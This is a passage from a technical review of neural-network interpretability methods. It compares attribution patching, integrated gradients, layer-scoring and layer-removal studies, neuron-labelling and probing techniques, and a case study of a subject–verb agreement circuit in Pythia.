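Both arguments are sound, but their conclusions are limited. The theorem no longer guarantees failure, but nothing guarantees success at predicting how the output responds to a small change in a neuron, because the training only optimizes the choice of which components to keep. The scores are also relative, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a component has no effect, and a negative score doesn't mean that it lowers the output. And because the scores describe a whole dataset of prompts, they can't explain a single prediction.

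Training is less sensitive to its settings than in earlier mask methods, but it still needs some tuning. For whole heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues only had to tune the learning rate. For individual neurons, they also had to change a setting of the Adam optimiser. At that setting's usual value, Adam's first update depends only on the sign of each gradient, so a neuron with a tiny effect moves as far as one with a large effect.

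### Choosing a method

The main differences in cost are between methods that need extra computation for each component and methods that score all components together.

| Method | Computation | What the scores estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component and prompt | Nothing, since it measures the effect of each patch directly |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt | The effect of each single patch |
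| Second-order correction | One extra backward pass per component, or more with several steps | The same, more accurately |
| Correction from exact patches | Attribution patching plus a chosen number of patches | The same, more accurately |
| Integrated gradients | About ten backward passes per prompt | Each component's share of the total change |
| GIM | As for attribution patching | The effect of changing several components together |
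| RelP | As for attribution patching | Each component's contribution with attention weights held fixed |
| Matryoshka Attribution | About 500 training steps for heads and blocks, 5,000 for neurons, once per task | The order in which to keep components |

The figure for integrated gradients applies when all components move along the path together. Zhang and Wang instead moved one head at a time. They estimate that this would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more, so they used this method only on smaller models.

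Attention heads and whole blocks are often few enough to patch individually, without gradient estimates. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, and most research groups have enough compute to patch each one on a few dozen prompts. Gradient estimates are useful for hidden neurons, where exact patching takes hundreds of thousands of passes.

RelP is a sensible first choice for hidden neurons because it takes little compute and performed well on subject-verb agreement. If the behaviour depends on where the model directs its attention, plain attribution patching or GIM is safer, because RelP leaves that out. Matryoshka Attribution is worth the longer training for finding a small set of components that can carry out a task, if there are enough matched prompts to train on. For average effects over thousands of prompts, Zhang and colleagues' correction is probably worth calibrating.

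Patching a few dozen components is a worthwhile check on any estimate of single-patch effects before relying on its ranking. The sample should include some low-scoring components, because checking only the top of the list would miss those ranked too low, such as GPT-2's repeated-name head, which attribution patching placed 27th. If the estimates and measurements disagree, as they did for π0.5, the remaining compute is better used for exact patches of larger components.

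## Scoring layers and groups of layers

One can score a whole layer either by adding up the scores of its neurons or by treating the layer as a single component and removing it. Both methods are difficult because layers work in sequence, so the same contribution may pass through several of them.

### Adding up neuron scores

Dhamdhere and colleagues score a set of related neurons in one layer by summing the neurons' signed conductances. This works for part of a layer but can't be used to compare whole layers. Because conductance is complete, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes, every hidden layer of a network without skip connections gets the same total, even a layer that only copies its input.

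Adding up absolute values shows how strongly a layer's neurons push the output in either direction. In network A, the conductances of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3 have a signed sum of 0.7 and an absolute sum of 1.3. A layer with scores of 10 and −9.3 has the same signed sum but an absolute sum of 19.3. The larger absolute sum may mean that the layer holds strong evidence on both sides, or only that its two neurons always cancel each other out. The result also depends on whether scores are averaged over prompts before or after taking absolute values. If a neuron scores +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, averaging first gives 0, and taking absolute values first gives 1.

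Absolute sums also favour wide layers. An MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 3.5 times as many hidden neurons as output numbers, so if the scores have the same average size, the hidden neurons' total is 3.5 times as large. Signed sums grow more slowly with width, because scores with random signs partly cancel. Dividing by the width removes the advantage but can hide a few strong neurons. For example, ten neurons that score 1 among 10,000 that score nearly 0 give an average of about 0.001. One can also count how many of the network's top 100 neurons each layer contains, though a wide layer will contain more by chance.

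In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used absolute sums to study anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, and before each one they put a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and a low or high number. Their output metric was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option matching the irrelevant number. They scored the connections between components with a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. They then computed each layer's share of the total absolute score, counting each connection under the layer where it starts.

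The largest shares were in the middle and late layers of the Qwen2.5 models but in the earlier layers of the Llama 3.1 models, where the shares dropped sharply after the middle. Low and high numbers gave almost identical profiles within each model, with correlations above 0.99. This count favors early layers because their components connect to more later ones. That may exaggerate the early peak in Llama, but it can't explain the later peak in Qwen. Instruction tuning left the profiles much the same but changed which connections mattered most, so two models with similar layer scores may still rely on different connections.

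### When the scores add up to the output

As with conductance, a layer's scores add up to the change in the output only if its activations form a cut, a set that every path from input to output crosses once. In a transformer, the residual stream after a given layer is a cut if it includes all token positions. The output of a single attention or MLP block is not a cut, because a skip connection carries the residual stream around the block.

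Network B has two blocks, m1 and m2, and a residual stream that consists of a single number:

r0 = x

m1 = 2 r0

r1 = r0 + m1

m2 = r1

F = r1 + m2

At x = 1, r0 is 1, m1 is 2, r1 and m2 are both 3, and F is 6. All of these values are 0 at the baseline x = 0, so the change in F to explain is 6.

The network is linear, so a component's conductance is its gradient times the change in its activation. The gradient of F with respect to r1 is 2 and r1 rises by 3, which gives the full 6. The gradient for m1 is also 2, because m1 reaches F both directly and through m2. But m1 rises by only 2, so it scores 4. The gradient for m2 is 1, and its score is 3.

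Captum computes its convergence delta assuming that a layer's scores must add up to the change in the output. The gap would be 2 for m1 and 3 for m2, regardless of the number of integration steps. A large delta for a single block may therefore come from the skip connection rather than numerical error.

### Direct and total effects

Ablating the blocks of network B gives these results:

| Blocks removed | F | Drop from 6 |
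|---|---|---|
| m1 | 2 | 4 |
| m2 | 3 | 3 |
| m1 and m2 | 1 | 5 |

The separate drops add up to 7, but removing both blocks costs only 5. Listing the paths from x to F explains the difference:

| Path | Contribution to F |
|---|---|
| Around both blocks | 1 |
| Through m1 only | 2 |
| Through m2 only | 1 |
| Through m1 and then m2 | 2 |

Removing a block cuts every path that runs through it. The path through both blocks contributes 2, so adding the drops from removing each block separately counts that 2 twice.

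One can also write F as the sum of the terms in the residual stream, r0 + m1 + m2 = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. These direct contributions add up exactly to F because each path counts toward only the last block on it. But m1's direct contribution leaves out its effect through m2, so this method ranks m2 above m1, while ablation ranks m1 first.

Ablation measures McGrath and colleagues' total effect, and the direct contributions match their direct effect. They also define an indirect effect, which is the change in the output when a component keeps its value but later components take the values they would have had if it were ablated. If m1 stays at 2 but m2 falls to 1, F falls from 6 to 4, so the indirect effect of m1 is 2. Its direct effect is also 2, and the two add up to its total effect of 4. In a nonlinear network, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect.

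| Question | Measure | m1 | m2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the output fall without this block? | Total effect | 4 | 3 |
| How much does the block itself add to the final sum? | Direct effect | 2 | 3 |
| How much does it contribute through later blocks? | Indirect effect | 2 | 0 |
| What is its share of the 5 that the two blocks supply together? | Shapley value | 3 | 2 |

The Shapley values divide the path through both equally between the two blocks. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) treats the layers of a language model as players in a game to account for such dependencies, and estimates their contributions with a surrogate model. Its method for choosing which layers to remove matched or outperformed the other methods in its tests.

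Total and direct effects differ greatly in real models. In McGrath and colleagues' tests of factual recall, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The very last layers had a direct effect but a negligible indirect one, because few later layers remained to pass anything on.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures direct contributions in a language model. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the original token vector and the blocks' outputs, which add up to the final residual stream z, the logit of token t in a typical model is

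logit(t) = (1/σ(z)) Σₖ cₖ · wₜ

Here σ(z) is the normalisation factor, which depends on the size of z, and wₜ is the vector that the model uses to compute the token's logit, including any fixed scaling. With σ(z) fixed at its value from the original run, the logit is a sum in which each term is one component's score. Replacing wₜ with the difference between two tokens' vectors gives each component's score for the difference between their logits.

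A single forward pass gives the scores for every block or attention head. Only components at the position of the prediction get a direct score. Anything computed at an earlier word can reach that position only through an attention head, so its effect is counted in that head's score. McGrath and colleagues also subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, so that raising all the logits equally doesn't add to a component's score.

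The scores can mislead if a later component cancels an earlier one's output. Suppose m2 in network B computed −m1 instead of r1. The direct contributions would be 1, 2 and −2, and F would be 1. Removing m1 would leave F at 1, even though its direct contribution is 2.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this behaviour in a small transformer with four layers. They tracked the output of one head in the first layer by measuring how much of it remained in the residual stream:

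projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

In this formula, b is the head's output and a is the residual stream at a later point. The ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third layer. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from the six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, which is good evidence that the heads were responding to it.

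On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the logits. Janiak and colleagues also wrote prompts on which the first head seemed important, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". According to direct logit attribution, the head raised the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". The score was almost the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so it couldn't reflect information from the prompt about the cupboard. They recommend using prompts with different correct answers and checking the scores with activation patching, which is sensible for any model, although they studied only one head in one small model.

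Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) found a related problem in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. Their method starts with direct logit attribution and passes the credit back through earlier components. In GPT-2 small, first-layer components received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the IOI task. Components of the known IOI circuit in the third to seventh layers were credited 30 to 70 percentage points less often on matched prompts without the task, while the rate for first-layer components hardly changed. Chen and colleagues compare these first-layer components to a bias term, a constant added regardless of the input. Running the attribution on a prompt without the task is a simple way to find components that get credit whether or not the task is present.

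### Where neurons for grammar and meaning lie

Before 2021, research on language models often ranked layers by what their neurons encode. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, XLNet and two versions of an older model, ELMo. They joined the activations from all layers into one list, trained a linear classifier on it to label words, and ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. BERT and XLNet each have 9,984 neurons in this list, including the initial word vectors.

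Small groups of neurons came within about half a percentage point of the full accuracy. In both BERT and XLNet, labelling parts of speech took about 400 neurons (4%), finding short phrases took 1,000, and a demanding grammatical task called CCG supertagging took 1,500. The neurons for parts of speech and word meaning were mostly in the lower layers and those for syntax in the higher ones, except in BERT, where useful neurons were spread over all the layers.

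The ranking was more informative for some tasks than for others. When Durrani and colleagues kept only 20% of BERT's neurons in the part-of-speech classifier, accuracy was 90% with the top-ranked neurons and 28% with random ones. For CCG supertagging, the figures were 75% and 71%, so the location of the top neurons is much less informative for that task.

Training one classifier on all layers lets researchers compare them directly, but the size of a weight depends on the scale of the activation. Sajjad and colleagues note in their survey that the variance of activations differs greatly between layers, and cite a 2021 recommendation to standardise the activations first. Like any probe, the classifier measures what the neurons encode rather than what they contribute to the model's own predictions.

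### What the redundancy figures mean

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) reported in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* that 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's were redundant. They grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together over about 44,000 words, kept one random neuron from each group, and trained new classifiers on those neurons alone. Average accuracy over eleven language tasks did not fall.

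They also looked for the smallest set of neurons sufficient for each task. Deciding whether two questions mean the same thing took 10 of BERT's neurons, while finding short phrases took 750. They concluded that at least 92% of the neurons are redundant for any one task. They summarize this as no loss in performance, although the sets only had to keep 97% of the original accuracy.

Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from the input of a new classifier but left intact the network that computed the remaining activations, so these percentages are not the share of the network that one could delete. Durrani and colleagues point out that setting unneeded neurons in the lower layers to zero would also change the useful ones above them. "Redundant" here includes neurons that are merely irrelevant to the task.

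About 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers. This is probably partly due to the architecture. The neurons in the study are entries of the layers' outputs, and each layer adds to the previous layer's output, so the same entry often has similar values in neighbouring layers. Two strongly correlated neurons may therefore be the same entry in successive layers.

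### Removing whole layers

Removing a layer from a transformer means passing the residual stream from the layer before it to the layer after it. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020), Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues tried this on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained differently. They removed layers from the top, bottom or middle, alternate layers, or the layers that changed their input least. They then fine-tuned each reduced model on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

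Removing the top layers worked best when four or six of the twelve layers were removed. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, with a minus sign for an improvement.

| Top layers removed | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | −0.42 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2.91 | 0.89 | 1.81 |

Removing the bottom layers did the most damage in every model. The results also depended on the task. XLNet could lose nine layers and stay within one point of its full score at recognising equivalent questions, but BERT could lose only one layer and stay within one point of its full score at judging whether a passage answers a question.

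Removing the layers that changed their input least worked well for XLNet, where this rule selected layers near the top, but poorly for BERT, where it selected some lower layers. A small change to the residual stream can evidently be important to later layers.

Later studies of larger models found a similar difference between early and late layers, but also showed that late layers matter. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, without retraining, on ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it affected next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens hardly affected later predictions, except for some layers at the very top.

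Most of these late layers therefore resemble m2 in network B, whose whole effect is direct. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the current prediction, which fits the measurements well. They also conclude that the model underuses its depth, but this depends on what counts as good use, since refining a prediction is also useful. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same underuse in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning, but calls for better-validated measures of effective depth.

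The tasks in GLUE only require a model to choose a label or give a rating. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that removing layers reduces performance much more on tasks that require longer answers. After they removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained it on answers from the intact model, it kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests that required it to write text or code.

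Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all the weights of reduced models on GSM8K itself. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Errors in simple arithmetic explained some of the lost accuracy. On questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", where they checked only the first token of the answer, average accuracy over three models fell from 72.5% to 29% and recovered to 51.1% after retraining.

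They also removed single layers without retraining. Some layers made little difference, while others caused sharp drops in mathematics and coding but hardly affected summarisation, so a layer's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on another. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that the effects of removing single layers add up, and the effect of removing several can depend heavily on which ones are removed together. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports the effect of removing eight layers from LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion. LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K accuracy when the method avoided removing neighbouring layers, but only 40% when the method allowed it.

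### Why retraining changes the question

A network may rely on a layer that it could learn to do without. Suppose we remove m1 from network B and retrain m2 to compute 5 r1 instead of r1. Then r1 is x, m2 is 5x and F is 6x, the same as the original for every input. By this test m1 contributes nothing, although removing it without retraining lowers the output from 6 to 2. The test measures what the remaining block can learn, not how the original network computed its answer.

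The GLUE results have the same limitation. They show that the lower six layers of BERT are a good enough starting point for learning these tasks, but a model fine-tuned with all twelve layers may still use the upper six.

Leaving out the retraining causes a different problem, because the later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training. How much harm this does may depend partly on the model's architecture. *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping* (2020) found that dropping random layers during training did much more harm in transformers that normalise after each addition to the residual stream, as BERT does, than in those that normalise before each block, as most current models do. When retraining raises Llama's accuracy from 0.9% to 51.5%, some of the gain may come from later layers adjusting to unfamiliar inputs, and some from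 their learning to perform the missing layers' computations. We can't tell from the accuracy figures how much each contributes.

The result also depends on how long the retraining lasts and what data it uses. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion more tokens. After further fine-tuning, it solved only 23.9% of the GSM8K problems. Its developers reported better results after several more stages of training, so a failure to recover doesn't prove the missing layers were irreplaceable.

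To find out whether the existing model uses a layer, it is better to keep the weights unchanged and replace the layer's output with its output on a matched prompt. This disturbs the later layers less than removing the layer does.

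## Finding out what a high-scoring neuron responds to

An attribution score doesn't show what a neuron responds to, so Sajjad and colleagues suggest following up with methods that connect neurons to concepts, such as searching a corpus for the text that activates a neuron most. Four kinds of follow-up are common.

| Procedure | Starting point | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | One neuron and one input | A score for each pixel or word | Explains one activation rather than a general rule |
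| Top-activating examples | One neuron and a corpus | The inputs that activate it most, for a person or a model to describe | Depends on the corpus and ignores weaker activations |
| Concept overlap | One neuron and data with labelled concepts | The concept that best matches the neuron's activity | Finds only concepts that have labels |
| Linear probe | One concept and many neurons | A ranking of the neurons for that concept | May do well even with badly chosen neurons |

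Unlike the other methods, a probe starts with a concept rather than a neuron, so it can test a guess about what a high-scoring neuron responds to but can't supply one.

### Tracing a neuron back to the input

Applying integrated gradients to a neuron's activation shows which parts of a single input activated the neuron, but not how the neuron combines them.

Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ is 1 if a sentence contains "not" and x₂ is 1 if it contains "good". The neuron's activation is 1 on "not good" and 0 at a baseline with neither word. Along the straight line from the baseline to "not good", the gradient for each word is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second half, so each word scores 0.5. A neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 gives both words the same scores, so the scores don't distinguish the two neurons, even though "good" alone produces an activation of 0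 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

A simple way to tell them apart is to remove one word at a time and measure the activation again. Dhamdhere and colleagues started from a map of this kind when they looked for negation filters. Without such a check, a map can't show whether a filter responds to negation or just to one of the words.

### Collecting the top examples

The most popular way to label a neuron is to run many inputs through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most. In a 2017 study that Sajjad and colleagues describe, Kádár and colleagues took the twenty five-word passages that activated each neuron most and worked out by hand what they had in common. In 2019, Na and colleagues automated the search for common features. They split the top sentences into words and phrases, wrote artificial sentences that repeated each one, and kept the words and phrases whose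 sentences activated the neuron strongly. Sajjad and colleagues warn that the neuron may be responding to the repetition, because the artificial sentences are often ungrammatical.

The choice of corpus can also produce a convincing but false label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that a neuron's top sentences from one dataset could suggest a single, simple concept, while its top sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. The paper attributes this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to ordinary corpora covering only a small part of the range of possible English sentences.

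A narrow corpus can mislead. A neuron that responds to any number would look like a detector of match results in sports reports, and like a detector of ingredients in recipes. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing a proposed concept on several datasets. Another option is to generate text that maximises the neuron's activation, which may reveal a concept missing from every available corpus.

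### How much the top examples leave out

Even with a varied corpus, the top examples cover only a small part of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how small. They set each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded the effect on every one of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet. For neuron k and image x, the impact was

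Iₖ(x) = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

with each change expressed as a share of the model's total accuracy or loss. They then sorted the images by the neuron's activation and added up the absolute impacts from the top. The table gives the average share of a neuron's total impact that came from its most strongly activating images.

| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
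|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of a neuron's top 15 images has nearly nine times the impact of an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the neuron's effect. Of two well-known automatic labelling methods, MILAN bases its labels on about 15 images per neuron, which account for about 0.3% of the neuron's effect, and CLIP-Dissect uses about 100, which account for about 1.5%.

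These shares may be somewhat too low, because the damage from zeroing a channel's constant output counts as impact on every image, and because adding absolute values also counts small random changes in the loss. Mean ablation would be a useful check, but it seems unlikely to justify the usual practice, since the top 100 images would have to account for many times more of the impact than they do here.

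A neuron can also respond to something different at weaker activations. One neuron in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top images would show only snow and skiing. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as w₁ × "dog" + w₂ × "pet", and fit the weights to its whole range of activations. They test a description on new images. A separate image model estimates how likely each concept is to be present, and they compare the resulting weighted sum with the neuron's real activations.

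### Measuring overlap with labelled concepts

If a dataset has labels for many concepts, a program can search for the concept that best matches a neuron. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) did this for the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a smaller image network, trained to recognise scenes. The images had pixel-level labels for 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts and colours.

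1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image, and count the highest 0.5% as active.
2. For each concept, find the positions where its label applies.
3. Compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of positions where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.
4. Choose the concept with the highest IoU.

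For example, suppose a neuron is active at 50 positions and "water" applies at 70. If 30 positions are in both sets, the union has 90 positions and the IoU is 30/90, or about 0.33.

Mu and Andreas also allowed combinations of concepts with AND, OR and NOT. At each step, the search kept the ten best formulas and tried adding another concept to each. The best single label for one neuron, "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05 and was misleading. A formula with ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports grounds in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields.

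Over all 512 neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this gain is automatic, because the search can keep a shorter formula whenever a longer one would score worse on the same images. Even at 0.099, the neuron and its description overlap on only about a tenth of the positions where either applies.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. The fixed list of labels made some of these judgements difficult. One neuron's best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for vertical rails, so the formula looks arbitrary.

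They also applied the method to a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The available concepts were mainly individual words, parts of speech and the number of words the two sentences shared. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained a verb such as "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping". Relying on these verbs is a shortcut for predicting a contradiction. The scene network tended to be more accurate when its well-explained neurons were active (a correlation of 0.31), but the language model tended to be less accurate when its own were active (−0.60). A neuron with a clear label may therefore be following a crude rule.

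### Training a probe for a concept

A linear probe takes the activations of many neurons and learns to predict whether a concept is present. If z(w) is the list of activations for word w, c says whether w belongs to the concept, and θₙ is the weight on neuron n, training minimises

−Σ log P(c | z(w)) + λ₁ Σ |θₙ| + λ₂ Σ θₙ²

The first sum runs over words and the other two run over neurons. A neuron's score for the concept is the absolute value of its weight. Regularisation, the penalty in the last two terms, strongly affects which neurons receive large weights. L1 regularisation uses only the λ₁ term, L2 uses only the λ₂ term, and the elastic net uses both.

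Suppose two neurons have identical activations, like h1 and h2 in network A, and the probe's weights on them must sum to 1. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5, so a probe trained with L1 may keep only one of the neurons, and which one it keeps may change between training runs. The L2 penalty is 1 for weights of 1 and 0 but 0.5 for equal weights, so L2 splits the weight equally. The elastic net also splits it equally, but its L1 term pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero. In general, L1 is suited to finding a few specialised neurons and L2 to finding groups.

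*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared these probes on BERT and two related models. In BERT, the neurons that L1 and the elastic net ranked highest for parts of speech overlapped by up to 64%. L2's top-ranked neurons overlapped with those of any other method by at most 29%. Two researchers who chose different penalties could therefore report quite different "noun neurons" in the same layer.

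A simpler score, which needs no classifier, is a neuron's average activation on words that belong to the concept minus its average on all other words. In one comparison, the top neurons by this score overlapped by 66% with those of the elastic net and by 55% with those of L1. Both overlaps were larger than the overlap of either L1 or the elastic net with L2. This method can miss group neurons because it scores each neuron separately.

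Researchers often test such a ranking by training a new classifier on the selected neurons, but this is a weak test. Fan and colleagues tried it for parts of speech, with equal numbers of words inside and outside each category, so guessing would be right half the time.

| How the neurons were chosen | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 probe | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| L1 probe | 93% | 95% | 96% |
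| Difference in averages | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| At random | 81% | 86% | 92% |

A random selection of 100 neurons scores within four points of the L1 probe's selection. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier can memorise the task, although the information may also be spread over many neurons. Sajjad and colleagues mention control tasks as a partial remedy. The labels in these tasks are arbitrary, so high accuracy must come from memorisation.

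Fan and colleagues instead rated each method by how much the neurons it selected overlapped with those selected by other methods, and the difference in averages scored highest. They acknowledge that several similar methods could score higher than a better one because they agree with each other. Agreement between methods also doesn't show that the network uses the selected neurons.

### Checking the description

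A label needs to be tested, whichever method supplied it. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures that researchers use to judge how good a label is. Their first example is a neuron that is active on images of two dogs and a cat, but not on images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Precision is the share of label-matching images that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating images that match the label.

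| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall alone can't show that the label "animal" is too broad, and precision alone can't show that "dog" is too narrow. The limitation of recall is a serious problem for one of the most common tests, in which people look at a neuron's top images and decide whether a description fits them. That test measures only recall, so a label as vague as "animal" can get a perfect score.

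Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with a correct description and randomly deletes about half of its positive labels to imitate a description that is too specific. The extra labels test roughly doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too general. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably in more than 90% of cases in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ideal ones.

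Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1 score and IoU. Recall never fell in the extra labels test. But correlation failed when half the test inputs were chosen from those that activated the neuron most strongly. Bills and colleagues used this sampling scheme in a widely cited 2023 study to test descriptions of language-model neurons.

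Most failures occurred because the concepts were rare. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of 10,000 inputs and a description wrongly includes 10 more. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. A measure dominated by the thousands of inputs without the concept barely changes when a description makes this kind of mistake.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. Correlation was best at separating right from wrong descriptions, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. Hidden neurons rarely have such clear meanings, so the measures probably do worse on them. Oikarinen and colleagues present the sanity checks as a minimum requirement.

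### How a model marks the plural

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) combines attribution, intervention and labelling to study the neurons behind subject–verb agreement. It follows them through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random starting points. Pythia is a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The prompts were pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which call for "is" and "are".

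Yao and colleagues ranked neurons with RelP and treated the ranking as a list of candidates. To test a set of candidates, they measured the agreement gap G, the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. They computed two quantities:

necessity = (G − G with the set at its mean activations) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the set's activations from the other sentence) / (G − G′)

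G′ is the gap for the same two verbs when the model reads the other sentence in full. In the final Pythia-1B, G averaged 3.48 and G′ averaged −3.48. Mean-ablating a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head reduced the gap to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping in the circuit's activations from the other sentence moved the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. Intervening on that head and all the MLP neurons in the layers and positions under study, more than 6,000 times as many neurons, raised necessity only slightly, to 83%, and sufficiency to 88%.

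These tests showed that the circuit controls the choice of verb. To learn how, Yao and colleagues recorded the activations of the ten neurons at the subject's position on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 other words. All ten were strongly active on plurals and nearly inactive on everything else. One neuron in layer 9 averaged 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words. At this stage the model apparently marks the plural and treats the singular as the default, which an attribution score could not have revealed.

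The label "plural detector" needs one more check, because the neurons may partly respond to spelling. Yao and colleagues wrote 95 of the noun pairs by hand and found the rest by searching for words ending in "-s". A separate average for irregular plurals such as "children" would help settle this.

The other eight neurons act at the position where the model predicts the verb. Three raise the probability of the correct form, and five work against it. Ablating those five together widened the agreement gap by about 25%.

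The circuit also worked for new nouns and verbs, other sentence structures and 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where its sufficiency was 82%. Sufficiency dropped to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", so "the agreement circuit" would be too general a name. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the circuit is the whole mechanism. They built it partly by hand, adding some neurons that another method had suggested and removing three that made little difference.

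The training checkpoints show that the spread of importance across neurons can change while behaviour stays almost the same. Pythia-1B got 99% of the pairs right at step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, and 95% at the end. Over that time, the number of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position needed for 50% necessity and sufficiency fell from about 555 to about 31. In eight of the ten smaller models, it fell from between 345 and 766 to between 6 and 58. In the other two, training had setbacks, and the number rose again at the same points.

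Of the 21 Pythia-1B neurons in the set at training step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set. But the attention head that carried most of their information to the verb changed from one in layer 15 to one in layer 13. A ranking of the neurons alone would not have shown this change. Yao and colleagues found it by blocking one head at a time and measuring how much of a neuron's effect disappeared.

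### Separate neurons for separate kinds of task

The range of tasks that depend on a neuron may also indicate its function. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compared the important neurons for 46 tasks in four domains that correspond to separate networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The study used attribution patching on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

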